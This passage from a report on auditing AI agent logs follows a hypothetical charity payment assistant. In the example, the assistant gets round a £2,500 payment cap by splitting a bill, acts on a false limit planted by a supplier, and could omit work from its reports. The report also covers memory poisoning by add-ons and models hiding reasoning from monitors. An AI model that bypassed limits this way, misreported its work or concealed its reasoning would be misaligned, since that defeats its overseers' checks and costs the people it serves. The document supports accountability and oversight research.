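| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the log shows |
| Policy checkability | Does the log show whether the action complied? | Share of rules that the log is enough to decide |
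| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | A four-level scale, from no protection to digitally signed records |

Action recoverability needs two measures, coverage and fidelity, because a log can list every action but omit most of the details needed to reconstruct it. If the assistant makes 20 payments and the log lists them all but keeps only two of the eight fields needed to reconstruct each one, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%. The paper also supplements lifecycle coverage with a measure of how much of the run is missing, because a log that misses one phase in ten may have lost a single step or a thousand.

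The dimensions depend on one another. Nobody can check a rule against an action that the log omits, and all the other evidence is hard to trust if someone could have altered it unnoticed. A system counts as auditable when every main measure passes a threshold that the organisation sets, but the paper gives no guidance on choosing thresholds. Averages can also mislead, because a log with 99% of the charity's payments would score well even if the missing 1% included the two the director is asking about.

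### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The paper deals with structural rules, which software can check from recorded fields. The director's £2,000 rule is an example. Checking a rule π against a log L gives one of three results: comply, violate, or ⊥, which means that the log isn't enough to tell whether the rule was followed.

Let F(π) be the fields the rule π needs and S(π) the steps in the run that could supply them. The paper's proposition is that if any field in F(π) is missing from the log L for every step in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

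Checking the £2,000 rule requires the amount of a payment, whether the director approved it, and when. Suppose the charity's log holds the time, payee, amount and result of every payment but has no approval field. If the assistant makes a £2,400 payment on day 39, the log will be the same whether the director approved it at 10:15 or was never asked. An auditor therefore can't tell from the log alone whether the assistant followed the rule. Logging more payments in the same format wouldn't help, because those entries would also be the same in both cases.

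Nian and colleagues' own proof is shorter because they define a rule as decidable only when the log holds every field the rule needs. They call the proposition "not a deep result, but a consequential one". Their definition is slightly too strict. A £150 payment complies with the director's rule whether or not she approved it, so an auditor can decide that case even if the log has no approval field. Without that field, though, the auditor can't decide any payment over £2,000, and those are the payments people will ask about.

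Other missing fields can cause the same problem. If the assistant had split the £4,800 bill into three payments of £1,600, each would have been under the director's limit, and the auditor would need an invoice number to see that they belonged together. The charity should write down its rules first, list the fields that each one needs, and design the log from that list. Rules that depend on judgement, such as "Don't pay unreasonable prices", are harder to handle this way, and the paper leaves them as an open problem.

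### What was asked

The entry should quote the request or point to the saved message, and name the person who made the request. If the agent works for weeks, the entry should also record the standing task separately from the event that triggered the action. For example, a director might tell the agent to pay invoices, and a supplier's bill might later trigger a payment. If the log had a single "request" field containing the bill, the supplier would look like someone entitled to give the agent orders.

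A log entry needs a separate field for the agent's authority, which can change during the work. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes a separate record for every change in permission. Each record contains the old permission, the new one, the trigger and the person or system responsible. In the draft's example, an agent that can read a calendar is also allowed to write to it after the user approves. An auditor who replays these records in order can find what the agent was permitted to do at any moment, much as versions of a memory store show what it contained.

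The charity would have one such record, from day 1, setting the limit at £2,000. The supplier's email on day 20 would not create another, because a supplier has no authority to change the limit. On day 39 the limit in force would still be £2,000, regardless of what was in the approvals file.

If the harness checks for an approval and doesn't find one, it should record "none" in the approval field, because a blank might only mean that the harness never checked.

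### What the agent knew

The most direct evidence is the text in the context window when the model requested the payment. The harness can save that text in a separate store and put its hash in the entry. The hash alone isn't enough because nobody can turn it back into text, so a charity that kept only hashes could not find out whether the £2,000 rule was in the window. Most of the window repeats from one step to the next, so the harness can save a lot of space by storing each message once and listing the message numbers in order for each step.

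The entry should also list the memory items and documents that the agent opened, with their versions. A file name is not enough, because the approvals file held one rule on day 19 and another on day 39. In OpenTelemetry's standard for recording a search, the query and the returned documents are both opt-in fields, and each document needs only an identifier and a relevance score. A charity that turned these fields on would learn that the assistant had found the approvals file, but not which version of it.

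The entry must also identify the model and its configuration. Ojewale and colleagues recommend versioning prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, with a person and a time recorded for every change. The charity could give each combination of these and its other logged settings a configuration number. The log entry then needs only that number, and the configuration record can show who approved the set-up. Ojewale and colleagues' trail covers events such as fine-tuning and deployment but not an agent's individual tool calls, so an organisation also needs a log of those calls, linked to the trail.

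### What changed

For each action, the entry should record the target, its state before and after, and whether the change is reversible. These values should come from the system that holds the target. For a file, the two states can be version numbers. A sent email has no earlier state to restore, so the harness should keep a copy of the message.

Two balance readings are not conclusive evidence of a transfer, because another payment could reach the account between them. The entry should therefore include the bank's reference for the transfer.

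Better records of changes would have helped in two cases described earlier. In the case of Summer Yue's inbox, an entry for each deleted message, with its identifier and its folder before and after, would have shown how many emails the agent deleted. In the Replit case, an "undo" field filled in by the harness would have shown Jason Lemkin that he could restore the database. The field should include an expiry date, because backups are eventually deleted.

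### The entry for the first payment

The charity's harness might write this entry for the first £2,400 payment. Every value is invented.

| Field | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | E-3907, day 39, 10:21:06 | Harness |
| Matching entry from before the payment | E-3906, 10:21:03 | Harness |
| Trace and parent | T-39, decision 31 | Harness |
| Asked: standing task | Check and pay supplier invoices (day 1, transcript 1) | Director's saved message |
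| Asked: trigger | Invoice NV-212 for £4,800 from Northside Van Hire | Email tool |
| Asked: acting for | The director, using payment key 2 | Harness |
| Asked: authority relied on | Approvals file, version 2 | Assistant |
| Asked: approval | None | Harness's list of approvals |
| Known: context | Saved copy C-3906, hash 7be1…90d4 | Harness |
| Known: memory opened | Approvals file, version 2; Northside file, version 5 | Memory store |
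| Known: documents retrieved | Invoice NV-212; order 88 | Email and file tools |
| Known: model and configuration | Model version 5.1, configuration 14 | Harness |
| Changed: action | Transfer of £2,400 to Northside Van Hire, marked "decision 31" | Payment tool |
| Changed: before | £4,800 owed on NV-212; balance £18,240 | Accounts software and bank |
| Changed: after | £2,400 owed on NV-212; balance £15,840; bank reference B-77120 | Accounts software and bank |
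| Changed: undo | The assistant can't reverse it; the charity can ask for a refund | Payment tool |

An auditor can now determine whether this payment broke the £2,000 rule. The amount is over the limit, the approval field contains "none", and no permission record after day 1 changes the limit. The memory row points to version 2 of the approvals file, which leads the auditor to day 20. The invoice number links this payment to the second one.

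The entry has no field stating that the payment complied with the rules. The harness could check only the rules it had, and on day 39 its only rule was the payment tool's £2,500 cap, which the payment did not exceed. If the harness records the result of a check, it should also record which rule it checked.

The source column matters because the assistant supplied one of the values. "Authority relied on" is the assistant's account of its reason, while the memory row shows what the assistant opened. Here the two match. If they didn't, the auditor should give more weight to the memory store.

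### Why the harness should write it

The studies of coding agents showed that agents often misreport their work, and an agent that writes its own log can omit an action without leaving any sign. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's own records can be useful for monitoring, but argue that they can't give an outsider proof which the agent's side can't later deny.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, allows agents with little or no verified identity to write their own log entries, and says they should declare this. For agents with stronger verification, it recommends that a separate component write the entries, such as a gateway that every tool call passes through. That component must include its own identifier in the entries it writes.

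The charity's harness falls between these two arrangements. It handles the model's request and the tool's reply, so it can record what happened without relying on the model's account. But the same supplier probably runs the harness and the agent, and Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a recorder in the same host process as the agent might collude with it. The agent should have no write access to the log, as with the rest of the artifact trail.

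The harness also can't observe what happens inside the bank. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, the agent's side and the outside service each produce records, so that an auditor can compare them. The bank statement already gives the charity's auditor one such record. The proposed design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what it did, or if everyone involved colludes.

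Sharif requires one log entry before and another after any payment by a system that EU law classes as high-risk. The charity's assistant may well fall outside that class, but the practice is still sensible. An entry written only afterwards can't prove that any check came before the payment, and if the harness crashes halfway through, there may be no entry at all.

Recording every call this way doesn't have to slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program some of their team helped build, which intercepts tool calls, checks them against rules and logs the arguments, output and decision. In a test of 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The figure doesn't include the time needed to save the context window, the largest item in the charity's entry.

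### Following a request through sub-agents

One agent may give part of a job to another, known as a sub-agent. Suppose the charity's assistant had passed the Northside payment to a sub-agent that handles bank transfers. Without further information, the payment tool's log would record only the sub-agent's name.

Kühlewind and Birkholz solve this with identifiers that travel with the work. Every entry has its own number, a trace number shared by the whole job, and the number of the parent entry that led to it. For the charity, the chain would look like this:

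1. The harness gives the invoice job the trace number T-39 and records the director's standing task as its first entry.
2. The assistant's decision to pay has that entry as its parent.
3. A delegation entry has the decision as its parent. It names both agents and limits the sub-agent to one payment of £2,400 to Northside before noon.
4. The payment entry has the delegation as its parent and includes the bank's reference.

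The director can start from the bank statement and follow the parent numbers back to her own instruction. At the delegation step she can also check that the sub-agent received no more authority than the assistant had. Here it received more than the assistant was entitled to give, because the assistant could not approve £2,400 itself.

The identifiers are most useful when several companies are involved. In one of the draft's examples, a user asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes from the user's agent to a booking agency's agent and then to an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket they can't cancel. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

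An entry sometimes needs more than one parent number. If one agent checked the bank details and another checked the order, both checks affected the payment, so the payment's entry should list both as parents. Nian and colleagues describe this as recovering part of a network instead of a chain.

The two IETF drafts also use "parent" differently. Kühlewind and Birkholz mean the entry that led to this one, whereas Sharif means the entry immediately before it in the session. If the assistant checked its inbox between deciding to pay and paying, the payment entry's parent number in Sharif's format would point to the inbox check, not the decision to pay. A team that combines the formats should keep the two numbers in separate fields.

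### What the current formats cover

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded. Many of these fields are required only when the information is available. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the conventions still had development status and no official release in August 2026, two months after they moved to a separate repository.

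Other developers are trying to add what OpenTelemetry lacks. *Add initial audit logging pipeline (API, SDK, OTLP exporter, and autoconfigure)* (hilmarf, 2026) proposes code for OpenTelemetry's Java software that would handle audit records separately and include the actor and outcome. A further IETF draft by Sato adds fields for consent and for the scope of an agent's mandate.

PROV, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 2013, is the only finished standard among the formats compared here. It describes how any item came to exist, using three basic types: entities, activities and agents. A PROV "agent" is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility, so both the director and her assistant would count. PROV could record that version 2 of the approvals file was derived from the supplier's email, that the payment used version 2, and that the assistant acted on the director's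 behalf. Because it was designed for provenance in general, it doesn't require an approval or an outcome for each action, and two organisations could describe the same payment quite differently.

Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the outcome and whether the entry was made before or after the action. It forbids storing raw inputs and outputs, so a tool call's arguments appear only as a hash. This protects personal data but hides the £2,400. Nian and colleagues' proposition implies that the audit trail alone would not be enough to tell whether the director's rule was followed. The charity would have to keep the arguments in a separate system, which Sharif permits, and link them to the audit trail by entry number.

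Kühlewind and Birkholz describe four types of record, for actions, delegations, permission changes and interactions with people. The field names in these records are placeholders. Neither IETF draft has fields for memory versions or the target's state before and after an action.

| Part of the entry | OpenTelemetry, before the move | PROV | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Messages, opt-in | Can be described | Hash | Interaction record |
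| Authority | No field | "Acted on behalf of" | Trust level and optional policy reference | Scope, expiry and chain of delegation |
| Memory versions | No field | Can be described | No field | No field |
| Model and configuration | Model names and agent version | Can be described | Optional model name and configuration hash | Optional evidence of what was running |
| State before and after | No field | Can be described as two linked versions | No field | Only for permissions |
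| Whether anyone can undo it | No field | No field | No field | No field |

Both of the main IETF drafts are individual submissions, which the organisation has not endorsed. Sharif's expires in February 2027 and Kühlewind and Birkholz's in March 2027, unless they are updated. The history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) shows that the IETF also declined a request for a meeting on the subject in July 2026. Building a log around either draft's field names would therefore be risky. The charity could use OpenTelemetry to carry the identifiers, borrow PROV's relations for memory versions, and treat the four record types as a checklist.

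### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose a short disclosure form, the Auditability Card, for comparing systems that log in different ways. Five of its questions match the five dimensions, and the sixth covers what happens when logs are missing. They filled in a partial card for Aegis. The charity's answers here are invented and assume it has adopted the entry above.

| Question | Aegis | The charity's assistant |
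|---|---|---|
| Which actions does it record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and decision | Payments, emails and memory changes |
| Which phases? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation | Payments and approvals, but not compaction |
| Which rules can software check? | Configurable structural rules | The £2,000 limit, but not "pay fair prices" |
| How far back does responsibility go? | The immediate program and session, and part of the chain above them | From the bank to the director |
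| What protects the record? | Signed and linked entries, the highest level on the scale | Nothing yet |
| What if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | Bank statements and saved emails |

The charity's card shows two weaknesses in the log that a reader might miss because the payment entries are so detailed. The log doesn't record compaction, which is how the assistant lost the rule on day 12, and nothing prevents someone from altering the entries.

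The sixth question usually has no good answer. Nian and colleagues tested a method that places statistical signals in the text an agent generates, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, the method's attributions were 21.5% to 24.5% correct, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The method can't recover a missing approval, because the approval was never recorded in the text.

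The paper suggests that research papers, benchmarks and agent frameworks should include the card. The card would make vague answers easier to spot, but suppliers would fill it in themselves, and a buyer can't tell from "configurable structural rules" whether the log holds enough to check a particular rule. The charity should also ask for a sample entry and try to apply its £2,000 limit to that entry.

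### The scan of six projects

Nian and colleagues also argue that publicly available agent software is poorly prepared for audits. Their evidence is a scan of six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scanning program, Agent Audit, reads source code without running it. It reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them (44%) critical. In 64% of all findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

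The scan measured security, so it is only indirect evidence about auditability, as the researchers acknowledge. They go too far in arguing that a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. A payment tool might accept any amount the model requested while the harness logged every amount correctly, and a very secure tool might log nothing.

There is also good reason not to treat the 617 findings as confirmed faults. Only 134 were in the program's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the program, it automatically classed 615 of 680 initial findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide powers. The rate of false positives may be much lower for the six projects. Two of the six, Generative Agents and MLAgentBench, may be poor guides to products that handle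 money, because the first is a simulation of human behaviour and the second is a benchmark.

In one OpenClaw finding, an add-on instructed the agent to change MEMORY.md, the file that carries its long-term notes into later sessions. A hostile add-on could plant a false rule the same way, which is another reason for the harness to log every memory write.

A more direct test would run each project on the same task and check whether its log held the fields needed to decide whether a set of rules was followed. Nian and colleagues have not done a complete audit like this on any system, and they list predicting such gaps from source code as an open problem.

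## How should refusals, blocked attempts and approvals be recorded?

An action that doesn't happen is easy to leave out of a log because it changes nothing that someone could inspect later. The first £2,400 payment on day 39 left a bank reference, a lower balance and a line on the statement. The rejected £4,800 payment left nothing outside the payment tool, so it appears in the log only if the tool or the harness writes an entry for it.

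From that entry, the director can see that the assistant tried to pay the full amount, hit the tool's cap and then split the bill. Without it, the log would show two ordinary payments to Northside Van Hire, both for invoice NV-212 and both under the cap, just as it would if the parties had agreed to two instalments. The decision note also mentions the rejection, but the assistant drafted that part.

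Nian and colleagues find that agent traces rarely show retries, fallbacks and approvals as separate phases. Their coverage measure can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that systems may need to log the start and end of each phase, but they do not solve the problem.

### Five kinds of non-action

A single status such as "not done" would hide differences that matter to an investigator.

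| What happened | Who can observe it | What the entry needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | The harness, which receives text and no tool call | The request, the model's stated reason and the model version |
| A rule blocks the action | The program that applies the rule | The attempted action, the rule and its version, and the values compared |
| A person denies it | The software that shows the approval prompt | The action, the person, the time and any reason given |
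| The tool fails | The harness sees the error, but only the outside service knows whether the action took effect | The error and the result of a later check with the service |
| The agent quietly does part of the task | Nobody, from any single step | The items requested, the items completed and the difference |

Each entry should also link to the next attempt at the same job, if there was one.

Blocked attempts, crashes and timeouts are easy to confuse. When the payment tool rejects a payment for exceeding the cap, the harness may receive an error message, just as it would after a crash. If the harness labels both "failed", the blocked payment looks like a technical fault. After a timeout, the bank may have made the payment even though its reply never arrived, so the log entry should stay open until someone checks.

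Existing formats make only some of these distinctions. Sharif's format allows five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. "Denied" covers denials by any policy or authorisation check, with optional reason codes. None of the nine listed codes fits an amount over a cap, but developers can add their own. Claude Code's monitoring documentation lists codes that show whether a decision came from a setting, a hook or the user. In a guide for the monitoring company Elastic, Niemi notes that Claude Code logs permission decisions separately from tool results, but by default hides tool arguments, such as a payment's amount.

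Models usually decline requests in ordinary prose, which software can't reliably recognise as a refusal. The charity could give its assistant a "decline" tool that takes an invoice number and a reason. The reason would still be the model's own account, but the refusal would have a log entry like any other action.

Partial work is harder to detect because every logged step may have succeeded. Suppose ten invoices arrive, and the assistant pays eight, declines one and reports that the inbox is clear. People will notice the missing invoice only if they compare the invoices received with the outcomes recorded. The harness should save the list of invoices before the assistant starts, so that the assistant can't omit the same invoice from both the list and the outcomes. A looser task, such as "tidy up the supplier files", has no such list, so a person or a second model has to judge the result.

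### Retry chains

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that agents are designed to look for another way to do a task when a person denies an action. This is useful when the agent can finish the job without a sensitive file, but it can feel like overreach when the person objected to the action's purpose.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an upload of a report to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode, which uses a model to review actions in place of most approval prompts, blocked the second attempt. An investigator who saw only the blocked attempt might suspect a deliberate leak, but the earlier failed upload suggests a clumsy workaround.

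Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without getting round the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. These limits wouldn't have caught the charity's assistant, which was blocked once and then succeeded twice, but linking its attempts by invoice number would have.

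| Entry | Attempt on NV-212 | Outcome | Rule or approval | Retry of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-3902, 10:19 | Pay £4,800 | Blocked | Payment tool's £2,500 cap | None |
| E-3906, 10:21 | Pay £2,400 | Executed | No approval | E-3902 |
| E-3908, 10:22 | Pay £2,400 | Executed | No approval | E-3902 |

The harness could also use the link while the agent is working. If the harness had required the director's approval for any payment on a previously blocked invoice, the assistant would have had to stop at 10:21.

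### A check for missing outcomes

If the harness records each attempt before anything decides on it, a simple sum can find missing outcomes:

attempts = executed + refused or blocked + failed + pending

Suppose the harness recorded 12 attempts on day 39. Eight succeeded, two were refused or blocked (the £4,800 payment and an email the director refused to approve), one failed, and one was still waiting for approval. These add up to 12, so every attempt is accounted for.

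If the harness had crashed before it recorded the £4,800 rejection, the outcomes would add up to 11, and matching them to attempts by number would show that E-3902 has no outcome. The matching is needed because totals alone can hide two errors that cancel out. Each pending entry also needs a start time and a deadline, or lost outcomes could stay marked "pending" indefinitely.

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes a similar check for requests to generate content. Every recorded attempt must have exactly one outcome, which can be a denial, a generated result or an error. The draft interprets mismatches as follows:

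- An attempt without an outcome is still in progress, or its log is incomplete.
- An outcome without an attempt points to a logging failure or a fabricated outcome.
- Two outcomes for one attempt mean that the data are unreliable.

Kamimura also requires the system to record each attempt before any safety check begins. If it recorded only the requests that passed, the sum would always balance, and readers could learn nothing about refusals from it.

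The check covers only attempts that reached the recorder and stayed in the log. If someone deleted both the £4,800 attempt and its rejection, the remaining 11 attempts would still match 11 outcomes. If the assistant used a browser to pay through the bank's website, the payment tool's log would not include the attempt. The bank statement would show a successful payment of this kind, but probably not a rejected one. Counting tool calls also misses cases where the model declines without calling a tool, so the charity should also compare the number of invoices with the number of outcomes.

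Kamimura's format is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, and it lists no known outside implementations. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes a different kind of evidence, based on deliberate tests. The operator attacks a fresh copy of the system that controls an agent, then publishes a signed record with the exact refusal message and every event from the test. A reader can check that the forbidden event is absent. For the charity, such a test could show that the payment tool rejects a £4,800 payment, but not what happened on day 39. The operator runs the tests itself, and the record doesn't prove that it tested the version in use.

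### How much does an approval prove?

If the director had approved the payments, the log would contain her name, but she might have clicked without reading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. In each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, a vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated alternative.

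Other researchers have found similar results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Those who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. Another group set standing rules first, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the actions they saw that went beyond the task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative.

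Better approval prompts help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompt designs with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks fine, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

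| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The third design improved on the first, but it also included extra information. The evidence that rearranging the same facts helps is weaker, because the adjusted reduction was 7.9 points and its 95% interval includes zero, running from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

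On day 39, the prompt "Pay £2,400 to Northside Van Hire?" would have been easy to approve. A prompt based on Hossain and colleagues' design would show that the payment covers half of a £4,800 invoice, that the payment tool has just rejected the full amount, and that the director's limit is £2,000.

### What an approval record needs

An approval record should therefore include what the person saw as well as what they decided. Suppose the assistant had asked the director about the full invoice, and the payment tool's cap had allowed it. The harness might have saved this invented record:

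| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Shown | Saved copy of the prompt, with its hash |
| Approved action | One payment of £4,800 to Northside Van Hire for NV-212, to the account on file |
| Rule | Director's £2,000 limit, day 1 version |
| Decision | Approved by the director, day 39, 10:32 |
| Expiry | 10:47, or after one payment |
| Carries into later sessions | No |

Two payments of £2,400 would not match this record, so the harness would have to ask again. If the director didn't answer by the deadline, the harness should record "expired", because silence is neither approval nor denial. It could also save how long the prompt was open and how many others she had answered that day, because an approval given in one second, after 50 others, is weak evidence of review.

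Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a stricter version. The approver uses a private key to sign a hash of the exact action, along with the policy version and an expiry time. The system that carries out the action must accept each approval only once, and whoever proposed the action can't approve it. An optional hash covers what the approver's software displayed, but Schrock says the record doesn't prove the approver understood it. The record also links the approval to a registered key, so someone else has to establish who holds it.

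Standing approvals need the most care, because a person gives them once and may then forget them. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, Copilot CLI and Codex separate a one-off approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. If the director had clicked "don't ask again" for Northside on day 25, a missing prompt on day 39 would result from her choice, not from a fault in the harness. Every action that relies on a standing approval should cite it, and the approval's scope and expiry should be stored with the director's read-only rules.

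Software can also apply an old approval to actions it didn't cover. In an early test, Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session, such as approval of a similar action, as consent.

### Does blocking make audit less important?

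Nian and colleagues consider the objection that blocking matters more than later audit. It is a good objection, because a correct limit would have kept £4,800 in the charity's account, while a perfect log would only have shown how it was lost. Blocking can also work well. Their program Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

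Nian and colleagues reply that blocked actions still need an explanation and allowed ones still need a trace. The invoice case supports this, because the payment tool blocked the £4,800 payment and the assistant got round the block about two minutes later. The record shows the director how the block failed. Records are also the only way to find out how often a check stops legitimate work or lets harmful actions through. The charity should still fix the cap before it improves the log, but the software that applies the cap can write the log entry at the same time.

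### When the refused request is itself sensitive

A log of refusals can end up storing the worst requests people made, or private details they shouldn't have typed. Kamimura's draft forbids storing the original prompt and keeps only a hash. Someone who already has the request can use the hash to show that the system refused it, but a reviewer with only the hash can't tell whether the refusal was right.

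The hash may not hide much either. Kamimura acknowledges that someone with a list of likely requests can hash each one and look for a match. If the charity's payment requests have a fixed form, 50 suppliers and every amount up to £10,000 give about 50 million possibilities, few enough for an ordinary laptop to try. Schrock allows salted hashes for sensitive values, where random text is added before hashing. This prevents such guessing as long as the random text stays secret.

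For most refusals, the charity can keep the outcome, the rule applied, who decided and a link to any retry in the main log, and put the request's text in a restricted store where it is deleted sooner. The written reason needs the same care, because a reason such as "refused to email Ms Khan's medical letter" reveals the private fact that the refusal was meant to protect.

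## Can a reader work out from the record why the agent acted?

The charity's linked entries for day 39 show that the payment tool rejected a £4,800 payment at 10:19 and that the assistant paid £2,400 at 10:21. The entries establish only the order of events, though most readers will infer, perhaps correctly, that the assistant split the bill to get under the cap. The director also wants to know whether the £5,000 line in the approvals file led the assistant to pay without asking her, and whether anything entitled it to do so.

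A record might support three different claims about that line:

- **It was there.** The harness put version 2 of the approvals file in the context window before the payment.
- **It influenced the payment.** With a different line in the file, the assistant would have acted differently.
- **It justified the payment.** The line was a good enough reason to pay without approval.

Log entries can establish what happened, but they can't show whether the line influenced the assistant, because no log can record what the assistant would have done without reading it. Whether the line justified the action depends on its content and on who had the right to set the limit, so the answer would be the same even if the assistant had never opened the file.

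### A run drawn as a graph

In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues distinguish these claims by representing a run as a provenance graph. Each node is either an item with content, such as an email or a memory item, or an event, such as a tool call. Nine kinds of labelled link connect the nodes, and an auditor needs different evidence for each kind.

| Link | Example from the charity | How an auditor establishes it |
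|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness gave the approvals file to the assistant | Harness log |
| Generate | The payment call produced a bank reference | Harness log |
| Update | Version 2 of the file replaced version 1 | The store's versions, if it keeps them |
| Trigger | The rejection caused the assistant to try again | Replay, unless the harness itself starts a step after an error |
| Depend on | Without the cap, the payment would have been a different amount | Replay |
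| Derive | The £5,000 line is a rewording of the supplier's email | Comparing the two texts |
| Support | The line, taken as given, is a good reason to pay without asking | A reader's judgement |
| Contradict | The £5,000 line and the £2,000 rule cannot both hold | A reader's judgement |
| Invalidate | The director's correction on day 43 makes the line unusable | Judgement, plus dates and authority |

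The harness can supply ten documents for a step that depends on only one, so a list of what it supplied overstates what influenced the model. On day 39, the tool's cap probably shaped the amounts, while the £5,000 line may separately explain why the assistant didn't ask the director.

More detailed logging can't reveal influence or support. Wang and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep logging at the level of steps and spend the money on the ability to rerun decisions and on clear instructions for the people who judge support. This advice seems right, provided the harness saves each context window, because nobody can rerun a decision without its context window.

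Each link should also carry its origin. Some links come from the harness, some from a person's or model's later judgement, and some from the agent's own statements, which are the weakest source. The "reason given" in the charity's decision note is a statement of this kind. If an agent cites a document d in support of a claim c, and a reader who compares them finds no support, the survey counts a citation error:

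Cited(d, c) ∧ ¬Supported(d, c).

When a false memory causes an action, as in the survey's example, the graph should have a trigger link from the memory to the action. Causing the action is not enough to justify a support link as well. When someone discovers the error, the new evidence gets a link showing that it contradicts the memory. The memory stays in the graph, so a later reader can see that it caused the action and that it was false.

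The charity's case is harder because the survey tests support by taking an item's content as given. By that test, "Invoices up to £5,000 go straight through" is a good reason to pay £4,800 without asking. But the supplier had no power to set the limit, and none of the nine links is specifically about permission. Wang and colleagues list a possible tenth link, from an action to the policy that permitted it. The charity should add that link, which would be empty for both £2,400 payments.

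Two careful readers may still draw different graphs of the same run. For example, they may disagree about whether a document that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. The survey recommends reporting how often annotators agree, because their level of agreement limits how accurate any automatic graph can be shown to be.

### Reasoning written before the action

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Suppose the assistant wrote this just before the first payment:

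> The payment tool won't accept more than £2,500. The approvals file allows invoices up to £5,000, so I can pay this one in two parts.

The model produced this text, and nobody has observed the computation behind the payment, so an investigator can't assume that the text explains why the agent paid. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a memory item it never mentions.

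Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In tests described in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning was substantially more effective in almost every setting than reading only its actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned at greater length also tended to be easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models struggle to shape what their reasoning contains, which is reassuring because it makes it hard for them to keep something out of it.

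Later results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, are less reassuring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

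According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, so these results are not evidence that the charity's assistant hid anything.

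OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without writing it down when their initial training improves their ability to predict text. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities, reasoning without writing and controlling what is written, imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

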